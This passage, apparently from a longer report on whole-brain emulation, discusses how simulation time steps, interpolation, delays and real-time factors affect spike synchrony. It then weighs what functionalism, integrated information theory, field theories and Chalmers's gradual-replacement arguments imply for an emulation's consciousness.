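The offset makes messages longer but not more frequent. The extra length still matters because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are memory and the links between processors, not processing speed.

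### How a grid creates synchrony

Suppose two unrelated neurons each fire 2,000 times, at 20 times a second for 100 seconds. A 1 ms grid has 100,000 possible spike times, so the neurons fire in the same step about 2,000 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 40 times by chance. On a 0.1 ms grid, they do so only about 4 times. In continuous time, they would almost never fire at exactly the same moment.

An assessor can allow for this by calculating the expected number of coincidences on the same grid. Skipping this step causes errors even with wider windows. The two neurons should fire within 2 ms of each other about 160 times by chance, but spikes on a 1 ms grid give 200, because the window includes five possible gaps (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 ms). A 0.1 ms grid gives 164.

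The grid can also lock the phases of neurons that aren't connected. Suppose steady input makes one neuron fire every 24.3 ms and an unconnected neuron fire every 24.9 ms. They drift apart by 0.6 ms per cycle, which adds up to about half a cycle after half a second. In a fixed-step simulation with 1 ms steps, each neuron resets at a step boundary and crosses its threshold during the 25th step, so both fire every 25 ms and keep a constant phase relation. Steps of 0.1 ms would separate these two neurons, but could still lock neurons whose intervals are closer together.

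A builder who considers only the size of the timing error can easily miss this false locking. Rounding each spike up to the next tick delays it by half a step on average, with a standard deviation of *h*/√12. For a 1 ms step, the scatter is only 0.29 ms, which preserves 99.7% of a 40 Hz rhythm and is well within the tolerance of 0.5 to 1 ms derived earlier from the brain's variability. But that tolerance applies to random errors that are independent for each spike, whereas grid errors come from a clock that all the neurons share and can repeat on every cycle.

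### The interpolation repair

Hansel, Mato and colleagues found in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* (1998) that standard methods need very small time steps to reproduce a network's synchrony correctly. They proposed a simple fix, which Michael Shelley also developed independently.

Suppose the threshold is 20 mV, and a neuron's voltage is 19.8 mV at the start of a step and 20.3 mV at the end. A straight line between the two values crosses the threshold 40% of the way through the step. The repaired method records the spike there and lets the voltage rise from its reset value for the remaining 60% of the step. The unrepaired method records the spike at the end of the step and omits that rise.

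Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, showed why a more sophisticated equation solver doesn't help without this repair. Late resets cause an error proportional to the step, however accurately the program calculates the voltage between spikes. In their network of 128 neurons, six-digit accuracy required these steps:

| Method | Step needed for six-digit accuracy |
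|---|---|
| First-order | 0.000001 ms |
| Second-order, with linear interpolation | 0.01 ms |
| Fourth-order, with cubic interpolation | 0.5 ms |

The last figure depends on synapses whose effect begins very smoothly. With a common synapse model that starts more abruptly, the fourth-order method gained accuracy at smaller time steps only as fast as a second-order method.

Interpolation also reduces the number of missed spikes. A voltage can rise above threshold and fall back within one step, so a program that checks only at the end of each step misses the spike. If the voltage would stay above threshold for 0.03 ms, a check every 0.1 ms misses it 70% of the time. The hybrid method also checks whenever a spike arrives, so it misses fewer.

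Morrison and colleagues repeated Hansel's test with 128 identical neurons that all excited one another and received steady input without noise. They measured synchrony as the variance of the network's average voltage divided by the average variance of the individual voltages, which is 1 if all the voltages move together and 0 if the neurons are asynchronous. A hybrid method with steps of 0.25 ms reproduced the correct synchrony, while a plain fixed-step method had considerable errors even with steps of about 0.03 ms. For both methods, getting synchrony right to about 1% required keeping spike-time errors in single neurons to 0.01 ms or less. When the two methods had equal single-neuron errors, the fixed-step method still distorted synchrony more.

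This result doesn't show that an emulation must time its spikes to 0.01 ms. Identical neurons with steady input and no noise synchronize unusually easily, whereas real cortical neurons are varied and noisy. The errors also disappeared as the network approached the asynchronous state, and a 1% error in synchrony may be much smaller than the variation within one person's brain. But the result is a good reason to test a plain fixed-step simulation of a strongly synchronous circuit before trusting it.

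False synchrony also creates a problem for the constitutive claim about synchrony. Spikes that coincide only because of the time grid are still simultaneous in simulated time. If coincidence were enough, a builder could make an emulation more conscious by choosing a coarser step, which is absurd. Defenders can reply that synchrony counts only if the neurons' interactions produce it.

### Learning makes small errors accumulate

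Brette and colleagues compared simulations using time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms with an event-driven simulation. A single neuron receiving the same random input soon fired slightly differently under each method. Strong input could delay, remove or add spikes, though the neuron's long-run statistics did not change. But in a network of 225 neurons, the choice of method could delay, cancel or create events in which most neurons fired together.

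Given the brain's own variability, this matters mainly if it changes how often such events happen.

The results were worse when synapses could learn from spike timing. Suppose three inputs arrive within one step and the first two are enough to make the neuron fire. With exact times, the learning rule strengthens those two synapses and weakens the third, whose input arrived after the neuron fired. A fixed-step program assigns all three inputs to the end of the step and strengthens all three synapses.

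Brette and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 such synapses for 1,000 seconds. With 0.1 ms steps, its average firing rate was about 10% higher than in the event-driven simulation. The rates came close only when the step was 100 times smaller. If each synapse received 5 spikes a second, an average of about 0.25 inputs arrived between an output spike and the end of its 0.1 ms step, so the program credited the wrong synapse for roughly one in four output spikes.

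Rudolph and Destexhe, two members of the team, had reached a similar conclusion in *How much can we trust neural simulation strategies?* (2007). The methods they compared differed drastically for synapses that learn from spike timing, and they argued that speed should not be the only criterion for choosing a simulator. This is the strongest case for keeping exact spike times in an emulation that learns. Like the fixed errors discussed earlier, a grid error can push synapses in the same direction every time. But we can't tell from one neuron with one learning rule how large the effect would be in a brain, and a rule adjusted to a 0.1 ms grid might do better.

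### Delays, order and lost spikes

A plain fixed-step simulation can represent only delays that are whole numbers of steps. With 1 ms steps, delays of 1.4 and 1.6 ms become 1 and 2 ms, so a difference of 0.2 ms grows to 1 ms. A delay of 0.3 ms must be rounded up to 1 ms because, as Morrison and colleagues explain, a spike sent without delay would reach some neurons in the current step and others in the next, depending on which neurons the program had already updated.

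In a 40 Hz cycle, a 1 ms time step spans 14.4 degrees and a 0.1 ms step spans 1.44 degrees. Delays from late spikes add up along a chain of neurons. If each spike is late by half a step on average, a signal that passes through five neurons arrives 2.5 ms (36 degrees) late with 1 ms steps and 0.25 ms (3.6 degrees) late with 0.1 ms steps. A signal taking a direct route would be less late, so the two would no longer arrive at the right phase relative to each other.

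The order of events within a step can matter too. Suppose a neuron is 1 mV below threshold when one input raises its voltage by 2 mV and another lowers it by 2 mV half a millisecond later. If the simulation uses exact spike times, the neuron fires before the second input arrives. If both inputs fall in the same step, they cancel and the neuron doesn't fire.

Parallel computers can also lose spikes. If two threads deliver spikes to the same neuron at the same time, both may read its old input and add to it, and the later write then erases the earlier one. Feng and colleagues avoid this in CerebroSim by assigning each receiving neuron to a single thread. The safeguard matters for synchrony because only spikes that reach the same neuron in the same step can be lost this way.

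Limited link capacity has a similar bias. Take the earlier neuron that has 100 inputs, each firing 10 times a second, and fires if 15 spikes arrive within 4 ms. Its inputs send one spike per millisecond on average, so a link that carries three per millisecond seldom delays independent spikes for long. But a volley of 25 takes more than 8 ms to get through, and no 4 ms window then contains more than 12 spikes, so the neuron never fires. Every spike still arrives, and the average input rate is correct. If the link instead discards whatever it can't carry at once, most of the volley is lost. An engineer who tests the link with asynchronous activity would miss both faults.

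Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, present a method that lets processors continue without waiting for every message. When a spike arrives late, the program restores the receiving neuron to its state before the spike was due and recalculates from there. If the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" that subtracts the effect of the mistaken one. The processors wait for one another only every 20 steps. The emulation can then have correct spike times even though its messages arrive late, but this takes extra memory and computation.

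### The steps that large simulations use

The usual time step is 0.1 ms. Feng, Zeng and colleagues used it in a model of a marmoset's cortex with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. They ran the model for 15,000 steps, or 1.5 seconds of simulated time. The Spark tests mentioned earlier used the same step for integrate-and-fire neurons.

Delays in CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation, range from 1 to 354 steps and average 75.7. If its step is also 0.1 ms, the average delay is about 7.6 ms and the longest is about 35 ms, which are plausible for a human brain. With a 1 ms step, the average would be an implausible 76 ms.

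Shrinking the time step quickly increases the computation required. Brette and colleagues point out that delivering a spike usually takes less computation than updating a neuron. For the neuron with 10,000 inputs, updates therefore probably account for most of the computation even with 0.1 ms steps, and halving the step doubles the number of updates. In Morrison and colleagues' tests, a plain grid was faster if spike-time errors above 0.023 ms were acceptable, while a version of the hybrid was faster when more accuracy was needed.

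A time step of 0.1 ms with interpolated spike times is a sensible first choice. The step is small compared with the natural scatter in the brain's spike times and with the gamma cycle, and interpolation removes much of the remaining error from the time grid. A 1 ms grid without interpolation is hard to justify for an emulation whose synchrony might matter. Neither choice is safe without tests on the actual network.

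### Testing whether the synchrony is real

The builder should first make sure that changing the step changes nothing else. If delays are whole multiples of the largest step in the test, they stay the same at every smaller step. Morrison and colleagues chose their delays this way. Random external input should also have fixed spike times, because a program that draws new random numbers at every step gives each run different input. The tests are then as follows:

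1. **Test single neurons.** Record the input to some typical neurons and replay it with steps of *h*, *h*/2 and *h*/4. The spike-time error should roughly halve each time on a plain grid and fall about fourfold with linear interpolation.
2. **Halve the step for the whole network.** Compare volley widths, phase locking and synchrony over several runs, not individual spikes, since chaotic divergence makes those differ anyway.
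3. **Randomize spike times within the step.** Do this first in the recorded spikes, then in a running simulation that can deliver spikes between ticks. With 0.1 ms steps, the added scatter is only about 0.03 ms, so a large drop in synchrony points to the grid.
4. **Compare methods.** Run the same network with a hybrid or event-driven simulator.
5. **Repeat the tests with learning switched on.** Run them for long enough that the synapses change noticeably.

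Suppose a synchrony measure is 0.30 with 0.2 ms steps, 0.26 with 0.1 ms steps and 0.24 with 0.05 ms steps. The second drop is half the first, so the value is converging on about 0.22. If recordings of the original brain range from 0.20 to 0.25, only the 0.05 ms step is accurate enough. The builder needs enough runs to know that these differences aren't due to chance.

| What the test shows | Likely fault |
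|---|---|
| Synchrony keeps falling as the step shrinks | The grid is locking neurons together |
| Randomizing only the recorded spikes lowers synchrony | The measure is counting shared ticks; the simulation itself may be sound |
| Randomizing delivery in the running simulation lowers synchrony | Neurons are locking to the clock |
| Firing rates rise as the step shrinks | The program is missing spikes or resetting neurons late |
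| A rhythm's frequency jumps between one step size and another | Delays are rounding to different values |
| Two methods agree at first, then their firing rates drift apart over minutes | The learning rule is using the wrong spike order |
| Synchrony is normal in quiet activity but falls during strong volleys | The hardware is delaying or dropping spikes |

Published checks are usually less demanding. Feng, Zeng and colleagues compared firing rates and plots of spike times from their new method with those from an older simulator, and attributed the small differences to random connections and background noise. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, compared spike statistics from two versions of their software running a macaque cortex model with 4.13 million neurons. Such comparisons are good for finding programming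 mistakes, but two programs that use the same time grid can agree closely and still share the same false synchrony.

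## Deciding whether simulated time or real time counts

An emulation can place every spike correctly and still need half a minute to compute one second of brain activity. Simulated time is the time variable in the model's equations. Wall-clock time is when the computer does the work. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, relate the two by the real-time factor:

real-time factor = wall-clock time / simulated time.

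If an emulation runs 30 times slower than real time, a 40 Hz cycle takes 750 ms instead of 25 ms, so the rhythm recurs only 1.3 times a second. If one neuron fires 5 ms after another in the model, the computer produces the two spikes about 150 ms apart. Both delays are a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees, and the slowdown leaves every other phase relation in the model unchanged too.

Existing brain simulations run at widely varying speeds. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes the mouse-cortex simulation mentioned earlier, which has 26 billion synapses and ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan. According to GeekWire, each simulated second took up to 32 seconds, and one of the project's leaders said that slowdown factors in the thousands are not uncommon for models this detailed. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors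 to whole-brain dynamics* cites a model of rat cortex that needs about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity. At the other extreme, Senk and colleagues review competing efforts to speed up a model of the circuit beneath a square millimetre of cortex, with roughly 100,000 simple neurons.

| Simulation | Speed | How often a 40 Hz rhythm would recur on the wall clock |
|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, detailed neurons | About 860 times slower than real time | Once every 22 seconds |
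| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Up to 32 times slower | 1.25 times a second |
| Square millimetre of cortex on 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 times faster | 800 times a second |
| Reduced version of the same circuit on BrainScaleS, an analogue system | 10,000 times faster | 400,000 times a second |

The square-millimetre model took several minutes to simulate one second when it appeared in 2014. Teams working on faster versions check that the spike statistics still match reference data.

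### Simultaneous spikes computed in turn

Even at exactly real speed, spikes that coincide in the model may occur at different times in the machine. In one of the runs that Senk and colleagues review, each processor core handled about 700 neurons. A core works through most of its neurons one after another, so if two of them fire in the same 0.1 ms step, it usually computes one spike before the other. If the program also estimates when each spike occurred within the step, it may compute the later spike first.

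When all the processors wait for one another after every step, two spikes from the same step can be no further apart in real time than the time the step takes to compute. That is 0.1 ms at real speed and 3.2 ms when the emulation runs 32 times slower. Both are 1.4 degrees of a 40 Hz cycle, because the cycle slows by the same factor. Processors that wait only every 20 steps, as in the method of Feng, Zeng and colleagues, could drift apart by up to 29 degrees.

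The computer's work often roughly follows the simulated rhythm, but it is physically very different from a volley of spikes. A fixed-step program does nearly the same work for a silent neuron as for one that fires. An instrument next to the chip would mainly detect the processor's clock, which cycles billions of times a second.

Analogue hardware is different because its circuits change continuously and physical time represents simulated time, so timing errors in the hardware become errors in the model. When the hardware runs at 10,000 times real speed, a signal that arrives a ten-thousandth of a millisecond late is one millisecond late for the simulated neurons.

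### Relative timing and a brain in pieces

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn, so for them the order and relative timing of events are enough. In the earlier example, a neuron fires when 15 spikes arrive within 4 ms. If the emulation runs 30 times slower than real time, those spikes arrive over 120 ms, but the neuron's voltage also leaks away 30 times more slowly, so it still fires. The same holds for every later neuron, including those that control speech, so the emulation would describe its experiences in the same words. It couldn't discover its own speed without an outside clock.

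Requiring spikes to coincide within a fixed wall-clock window also has odd results. If spikes counted as synchronous whenever they fell within one real millisecond of each other, BrainScaleS, which simulates ten seconds of activity in that time, could have synchronous spikes almost ten simulated seconds apart. On Fugaku, spikes only a tenth of a simulated millisecond apart could fail the test. Scaling the window to the speed of the neurons would fix both problems, but that amounts to accepting relative timing.

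Tononi points out that experience flows at a characteristic speed, and that nobody can speed it up to follow a film played a hundred times too fast. This is true of people because their brains still run at the usual speed when the film is sped up. If the brain also ran a hundred times faster, functionalists would expect the film to look normal.

A more serious difficulty comes from a short story. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain* (1981), imagines scientists who keep a friend's brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by inducing the right patterns of firing. After an accident splits the brain in two, they plan to join the halves with wires. They give up the plan because signals would take slightly longer to cross the wires while the rest of the brain ran at normal speed, which would garble the pattern. (Slowing the whole brain in proportion would have avoided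 this.)

Instead, they fit each half with a cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves no longer affect each other, so the scientists move them to separate laboratories and see no reason to run them on the same day. A colleague, Cassander, worries at each stage that they have removed something essential. The others always reply that neither half could register the difference.

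Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and an attendant who makes it fire on schedule. The attendants assume that the neurons must fire in the right order, although their predecessors dropped that condition for the two halves of the brain. An attendant called Spoilar applies the predecessors' reasoning to single neurons. He argues that if no neuron can register when the others fire, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience. Ordinary heads already contain such firings, so he concludes that the project is pointless. His own experiences might also rest on equally scattered firings, so he can no longer trust what they taught him about brains.

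The story shows that the argument "it couldn't register the difference" proves too much. Functionalists need to reject one of the story's steps, and the natural choice is the cartridge, because that is where the halves stop causing each other's activity. Slowing an emulation doesn't involve that step, because its spikes still result from earlier spikes, unlike those in a recording.

But this reply commits functionalists to the strange view that an emulation would be as conscious as a fast one even if the computer never worked on both hemispheres on the same day. Suppose signals between the hemispheres take at least 5 ms. A computer could calculate 5 ms of the left hemisphere on Monday and the same 5 ms of the right on Tuesday, exchange the spikes, and repeat. One simulated second would take 400 days, but every spike would have its normal causes and the hemispheres would be synchronous in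 simulated time.

That is hard to believe, and is probably the best objection to their view of timing. It is also hard to say what the extra day changes. An ordinary computer alternates between neurons in the same way, with gaps of less than a microsecond.

### The timing of a representation and the time it represents

Some of the discomfort may come from assuming that an experience of things happening together must itself happen all at once. The philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argue against this assumption. They distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. Someone who reads "Bill arrived after Sally, but Jane came before them both" learns about Bill first, although Jane arrived first.

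In their main perceptual example, a red spot flashes briefly, and a green spot flashes nearby 200 ms later. People see a single spot move across and turn green halfway. The brain can't have represented the colour change before the green light reached the eye, so people experience the events in a different order from the one in which the brain worked them out.

A critic could say that consciousness is delayed until the brain has finished editing, but Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that no test, from the inside or the outside, could distinguish this from an immediate experience that memory quickly rewrote. They conclude that there is no exact moment at which the content becomes conscious. That conclusion is disputable, since a fact might exist even if nobody can discover it. But their weaker claim, that the brain needn't use time to represent time, doesn't depend on it.

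The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that order in time is a special case, because seeing one event precede another requires perceiving the earlier one first. Dennett and Kinsbourne partly agree, accepting that some circuit has to receive signals in the right order to tell whether a spot moves left or right. Once the circuit has detected the direction, the result can travel around the brain with imprecise timing, as long as it arrives in time for the behaviour it controls.

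In an emulation, a circuit's timing requirement applies to simulated time. An event-abstracted emulation will get the wrong result if it discards the intervals between spikes before the circuits have used them, but discarding them afterwards might do no harm. The deadline for a behaviour applies to wall-clock time only if the behaviour takes place in the outside world.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's examples are a good reason not to insist that a one-second experience must take one second to compute. They don't show that a slow emulation has any experience, because they concern the content and order of experiences in people who are plainly conscious.

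### The hardware's own causes

Supporters of integrated information theory reject the functionalist approach because they apply their theory to the physical computer, not to the simulated brain.

Tononi's example of a system without integration is a digital camera whose sensor has a million light detectors. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but the detectors don't interact, so separating them wouldn't change how the sensor performs. Much of a conventional computer's memory is similar. The cells that store two neurons' voltages don't affect each other directly, and the processor combines only a few numbers at a time. The theory's supporters therefore expect such a computer to have very little integrated information, whatever it simulates.

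Speed makes little difference to this conclusion. Slowing a computer's clock leaves its circuits unchanged and only makes each state last longer. A system like BrainScaleS, which gives every neuron its own physical circuit, looks more promising under this theory, even though it runs 10,000 times faster than the brain.

The most troubling consequence is that integrated information theory may imply that an emulation loses its experiences when it moves to a different kind of hardware, even if it produces the same simulated spikes and therefore the same reports. Supporters can accept this because they don't treat reports as proof of consciousness. But then little that the emulation does supports their verdict, and nobody can calculate Φ for a whole computer to check it.

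### Real fields and shared resonance

In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), the biologist Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field, which EEG picks up. If he is right, simulated synchrony isn't enough to make an emulation conscious.

McFadden's argument starts from the unity of experience. An AND gate in a computer outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. But by the time the output appears, the inputs may already have changed, and no physical state at any one moment contains all the information that went into the result. He thinks the same is true of chains of neurons. A field is different because, at every point and every moment, it combines the effects of all the charges around it.

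Neurons' fields reinforce one another when the neurons fire together and tend to cancel when they fire out of step. McFadden adds that the field acts back on neurons close to their firing threshold, since voltage changes of less than 1 mV can alter their firing. Synchrony is therefore essential to consciousness in his theory.

The contrast between fields and gates is weaker than it looks. McFadden objects that a gate's single output bit can't encode both inputs, but the field at a single point can't encode all its sources either, because it has only a strength and a direction. He compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal that a phone can pick up anywhere in range, but the phone still needs time to receive a film.

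McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, applies the theory to machines. Engineers try to stop a chip's components from affecting one another through their fields, so he concludes that conventional computers are not conscious. He suggests hybrid hardware in which logic circuits would generate a field and respond to it. An experiment at the University of Sussex is a possible precedent. Researchers there let a chip's circuits evolve over 5,000 generations until it could distinguish two tones. Some components were necessary even though no wire connected them to the input or output, perhaps because they acted through their fields.

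McFadden's argument doesn't require a frequency of 40 Hz. It requires parts that are physically active together and a field strong enough to influence them, which hybrid hardware might achieve at another speed. An ordinary computer would fail at every speed, even with a simulated field, because that field would only be more numbers in memory.

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler defend a related theory in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (2019). They argue that everything resonates, and that things close together often come to resonate at the same frequency. They also assume that all matter has at least a trace of consciousness. In their theory, shared resonance combines many tiny minds into a larger one.

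The conclusion depends on the assumption about matter, and readers who accept that assumption still have to explain where one mind ends and another begins. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* describes experience as having a firm boundary, whereas electromagnetic fields fade gradually with distance, and proposes that the field's topology creates the boundary. Computers raise a further problem because a chip's components already share a clock signal. If that shared rhythm creates a mind, it presumably does so whether or not the chip is running an emulation.

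Christof Koch's objection applies to all theories of this kind. In an interview quoted at length in Hunt and Jones's *Fields or firings?* (2023), he compares the brain's field to the sound of a beating heart. Doctors learn a lot from the sound, but there is no evidence that the body uses it. Koch's own laboratory found that oscillating fields can shift spike timing in brain tissue, so he doesn't rule out a role for them, but he sees no evidence yet that the role is important.

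Hunt and Jones reply that magnetic and electrical stimulation from outside the head can change a person's experience, which would be surprising if fields had no effects. But stimulation also changes when neurons fire, so people who think consciousness depends on spikes would expect the same result. Hunt and Jones have better evidence from experiments in which activity spread without synapses through slices of brain tissue, but these show only that fields influence neurons. An emulation could calculate the field and add its effect to each neuron's voltage, so that its neurons fire as the real ones do. It would lack only the physical field, and no experiment has shown that consciousness requires the field as well as its effects on neurons.

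Functionalists accept any speed, while supporters of the field theories and of integrated information theory reject ordinary computers at any speed. Under any of these views, then, a builder using an ordinary computer has no reason to match real speed for the sake of the emulation's consciousness. A builder who wants to satisfy the field theories or integrated information theory has to use different hardware.

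### Slowed, accelerated and paused runs

An assessor looking for rhythms in recordings from the hardware first has to convert the frequencies to simulated time. On Fugaku, a rhythm of 1.25 cycles a second could be simulated gamma, though it would look like the slow waves of deep sleep.

Speeding up an emulation matters more morally than slowing it down. If functionalists are right, an emulation running 10,000 times faster than real time has nearly 14 months of experience in one hour. A fault that caused it pain could therefore produce months of suffering before its operators noticed. Slowing the run wouldn't reduce the suffering in a given period of simulated time, but it would give the operators more real time to notice the fault.

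Pausing an emulation lengthens one of the gaps between steps that every step-by-step simulation contains. Functionalists who accept gaps of a few milliseconds have no obvious reason to reject gaps of a year. On their view, the emulation experiences nothing during the pause and then continues mid-thought, learning of the gap only from outside evidence such as the date. On a field theory, a conscious machine would lose its experience when its field stopped and could regain it when the field restarted, perhaps like a patient after an anaesthetic. On integrated information theory, halting the program doesn't settle whether experience stops, because circuits that still have power may be able to affect one another.

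To resume properly, the emulation needs a saved file that includes the neurons' voltages, the state of the synapses and all the spikes still in transit. The average delay is 7.6 ms, so leaving out the spikes in transit would erase about 30% of a gamma cycle's worth of spikes, possibly including a whole volley. To continue exactly as it would have without the pause, the emulation also needs the state of its random-number generator.

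### Bodies and conversations

Wall-clock time matters when an emulation interacts with the outside world. Senk and colleagues recommend ever faster simulation except when the system must interact with the real world in a closed loop. If an emulation runs 32 times slower than real time, a three-second spoken sentence lasts 94 ms in simulated time. If its robot body takes half a second to fall over, it has 16 ms of simulated time to react, which is less than one gamma cycle.

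In a conversation, the computer can store the sentence and play it back at the emulation's own pace, although listening will then take 96 seconds. A simulated body in a simulated world also works, because both can slow down with the emulation. A physical body moves in real time, so an emulation controlling one needs a real-time factor of 1. A faster emulation can pause after each step until the world catches up.

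An emulation that keeps to that factor on average can still receive inputs at the wrong time. If the computer stalls for 5 ms, spikes inside the emulation keep their correct relative times, but a touch on the robot's hand arrives 72 degrees early in the emulation's 40 Hz cycle. The computer can prevent this by recording when each input arrives and delivering it after a fixed delay, as long as the delay is longer than the worst stall and short enough for the body to react in time.

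Real-time deadlines are tightest when an emulation is connected to living neurons. If an emulated patch of cortex sends volleys of spikes to a living one, the tolerance of about 3 ms at 40 Hz derived earlier from the V2 experiment applies in real time, whichever theory of consciousness is correct.

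## Testing the choice by replacing neurons one at a time

Philosophers have long imagined gradually replacing living neurons with artificial ones until no living ones remain. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that if chips with the same inputs and outputs replaced your brain cells one by one, you would probably go on speaking just as you do now. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers based two arguments about consciousness on this idea. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) still gave gradual replacement as a reason to think digital minds are possible. Whether the arguments apply to a rate-coded emulation depends on what each replacement preserves.

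### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers argues that experience depends only on functional organization, meaning a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. A description of this organization must be detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks a description neuron by neuron is probably detailed enough, but adds that "a coarser level might also work".

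The fading qualia argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organization as a conscious person but no experience.
2. A series of small steps connects the person to Robot. Each step replaces one more neuron with a chip that does the same job, so organization and behaviour never change.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
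4. If it vanishes at a single step, swapping one neuron switches off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it fades, consider Joe, who is halfway along and watching a basketball game. He describes bright red uniforms and a deafening crowd, but he experiences tepid pink and a distant rumble. He is rational and functioning normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
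6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious.

This leaves open whether Robot might see blue where the person sees red, which the dancing qualia argument addresses. If the colours differ, then at some point in the series of replacements between the person and Robot, replacing a tenth of the brain or less must change the colour noticeably. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that part as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again to the person, who would notice nothing because the organization stays the same. Chalmers originally found this even harder to believe than Joe's case, but according to *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024), he now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

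Chalmers offers both as arguments about plausibility, not as proofs. Both also require every replacement to preserve the organization that fixes behaviour.

### Units that match rates but not spike times

Suppose an engineer uses cheaper units that produce the right number of spikes at the wrong moments. "The right number" could mean three things:

- **Input-matched:** the unit responds to the input it actually receives. In each 100 ms it fires as many spikes as the original neuron would have fired, but at random moments.
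- **Average-matched:** the unit fires at the original neuron's long-run average rate, whatever input arrives.
- **Network-matched:** the engineer tunes all the units together, so that their rates are right once no living neurons remain. Before that, they may be wrong.

Input-matched units disrupt the living neurons they project to. The neuron described earlier responds to nearly every 40 Hz volley from its 100 inputs. If units that still fire 10 times a second replace a share *p* of those inputs, an average of 25 − 21*p* spikes reach the neuron in the 4 ms around each volley, and it needs 15 to fire.

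| Inputs replaced | Average spikes per volley | Volleys that make the neuron fire | Its firing rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.8 | Over 99% | About 40 |
| 25% | 19.8 | 91% | 37 |
| 50% | 14.5 | 49% | 20 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 4% | 1 to 2 |
| 100% | 4 | Almost none | Almost 0 |

Every input keeps its firing rate, but the living neuron loses almost all of its own firing rate. Most of this loss occurs midway through the replacements, so an engineer who stopped after 25% of them would see little wrong.

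Real neurons have different thresholds, and replacement units that shifted their spikes by only a millisecond would do much less damage. But the effect is probably common. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) presents evidence that fine spike timing matters across the senses and in many species. Synchrony within about 4 ms also changed firing rates in the thalamocortical simulations by Edelman's group.

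The changes then spread to the neurons that the affected neuron connects to. Those it excites fire less too, while those it inhibits fire more, which may cause a seizure. As in the earlier coin-flip example, stronger connections wouldn't repair this, so the person's behaviour changes unless something else supplies the missing volleys.

Average-matched units are worse because they ignore their input. In *Decorrelation of Neural-Network Activity by Inhibitory Feedback*, Tetzlaff, Helias and colleagues (2012) simulated networks of integrate-and-fire neurons and replaced the spikes the neurons normally receive from one another with unrelated random spikes at the same average rate. The statistics of single neurons barely changed, but slow fluctuations in the whole population's activity became more than ten times as strong in a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and more than a thousand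 times as strong in a purely inhibitory one.

Neurons share many inputs, which tends to make them fire together. In the intact network, inhibition rises with activity and cancels most of this effect. Units that ignore their input can't adjust their firing in this way, so replacing neurons can create correlations as well as destroy them. The team also tried random spikes whose rate followed the original population's from moment to moment. This reproduced the network's oscillations at the right strength, but the excess slow fluctuations remained.

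Network-matched units could work perfectly once every neuron has been replaced but badly while some living neurons remain. Suppose each unit sends two numbers, its firing rate and how tightly its spikes should cluster. Another unit can use these numbers, but a living synapse responds only to spikes. The engineer would have to add a converter wherever a unit meets living tissue, to turn the numbers into properly timed volleys of spikes. Chalmers's chips also need converters at the border with living tissue, and the surgeons remove the ones between neighbouring chips as the replaced region grows.

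### At 1%, 50% and 100%

Suppose the engineer replaces neurons evenly throughout the brain.

| Kind of unit | 1% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-matched | Reports normal | Volleys too weak for many neurons; reports change | No volleys; behaviour probably very different |
| Average-matched | A little noise; reports probably normal | Severe impairment | Activity unrelated to the senses |
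| Network-matched, no converters | Reports normal | Impairment | Reports normal |
| Network-matched, with converters | Reports normal | Reports normal | Reports normal, with no spikes inside |

When 1% of the neurons have been replaced, about 98% of all pairs of neurons still consist of two living cells, so synchrony is almost intact. The person is surely still conscious, but that doesn't show that consciousness can exist without synchrony.

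When half the neurons have been replaced, only a quarter of pairs consist of two living cells. With input-matched units, the person may say that things look strange, or may be unable to speak. Experience might well fade at this point, and Chalmers would not object, since he accepts that experience fades as people fall asleep, when their functioning changes too. Joe's case is absurd only because he functions perfectly while his experience fades.

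The argument therefore doesn't show that this person's consciousness survives. It doesn't show that consciousness is lost either, since people with badly impaired vision or speech are usually still conscious. Drawing a conclusion from the breakdown is especially risky with network-matched units without converters, because normal behaviour returns by the end of the replacement.

At 100% replacement, the input-matched and average-matched networks no longer share the original's organization. John Searle suggested that silicon implants might gradually paralyse the patient, and Chalmers replied that such a case is irrelevant to his principle, which covers only systems that keep the organization. The principle doesn't cover these networks either, so the fading argument can't be used for or against a rate-coded emulation of this kind.

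The version with converters is different because behaviour stays normal throughout. If the fading argument works at all, it supports the view that the final network is conscious, even though no spikes remain inside it. Anyone who holds the constitutive claim, that synchronized spikes are part of what consciousness is, must accept a case like Joe's somewhere in this series. This version is therefore the best argument against that claim in this debate.

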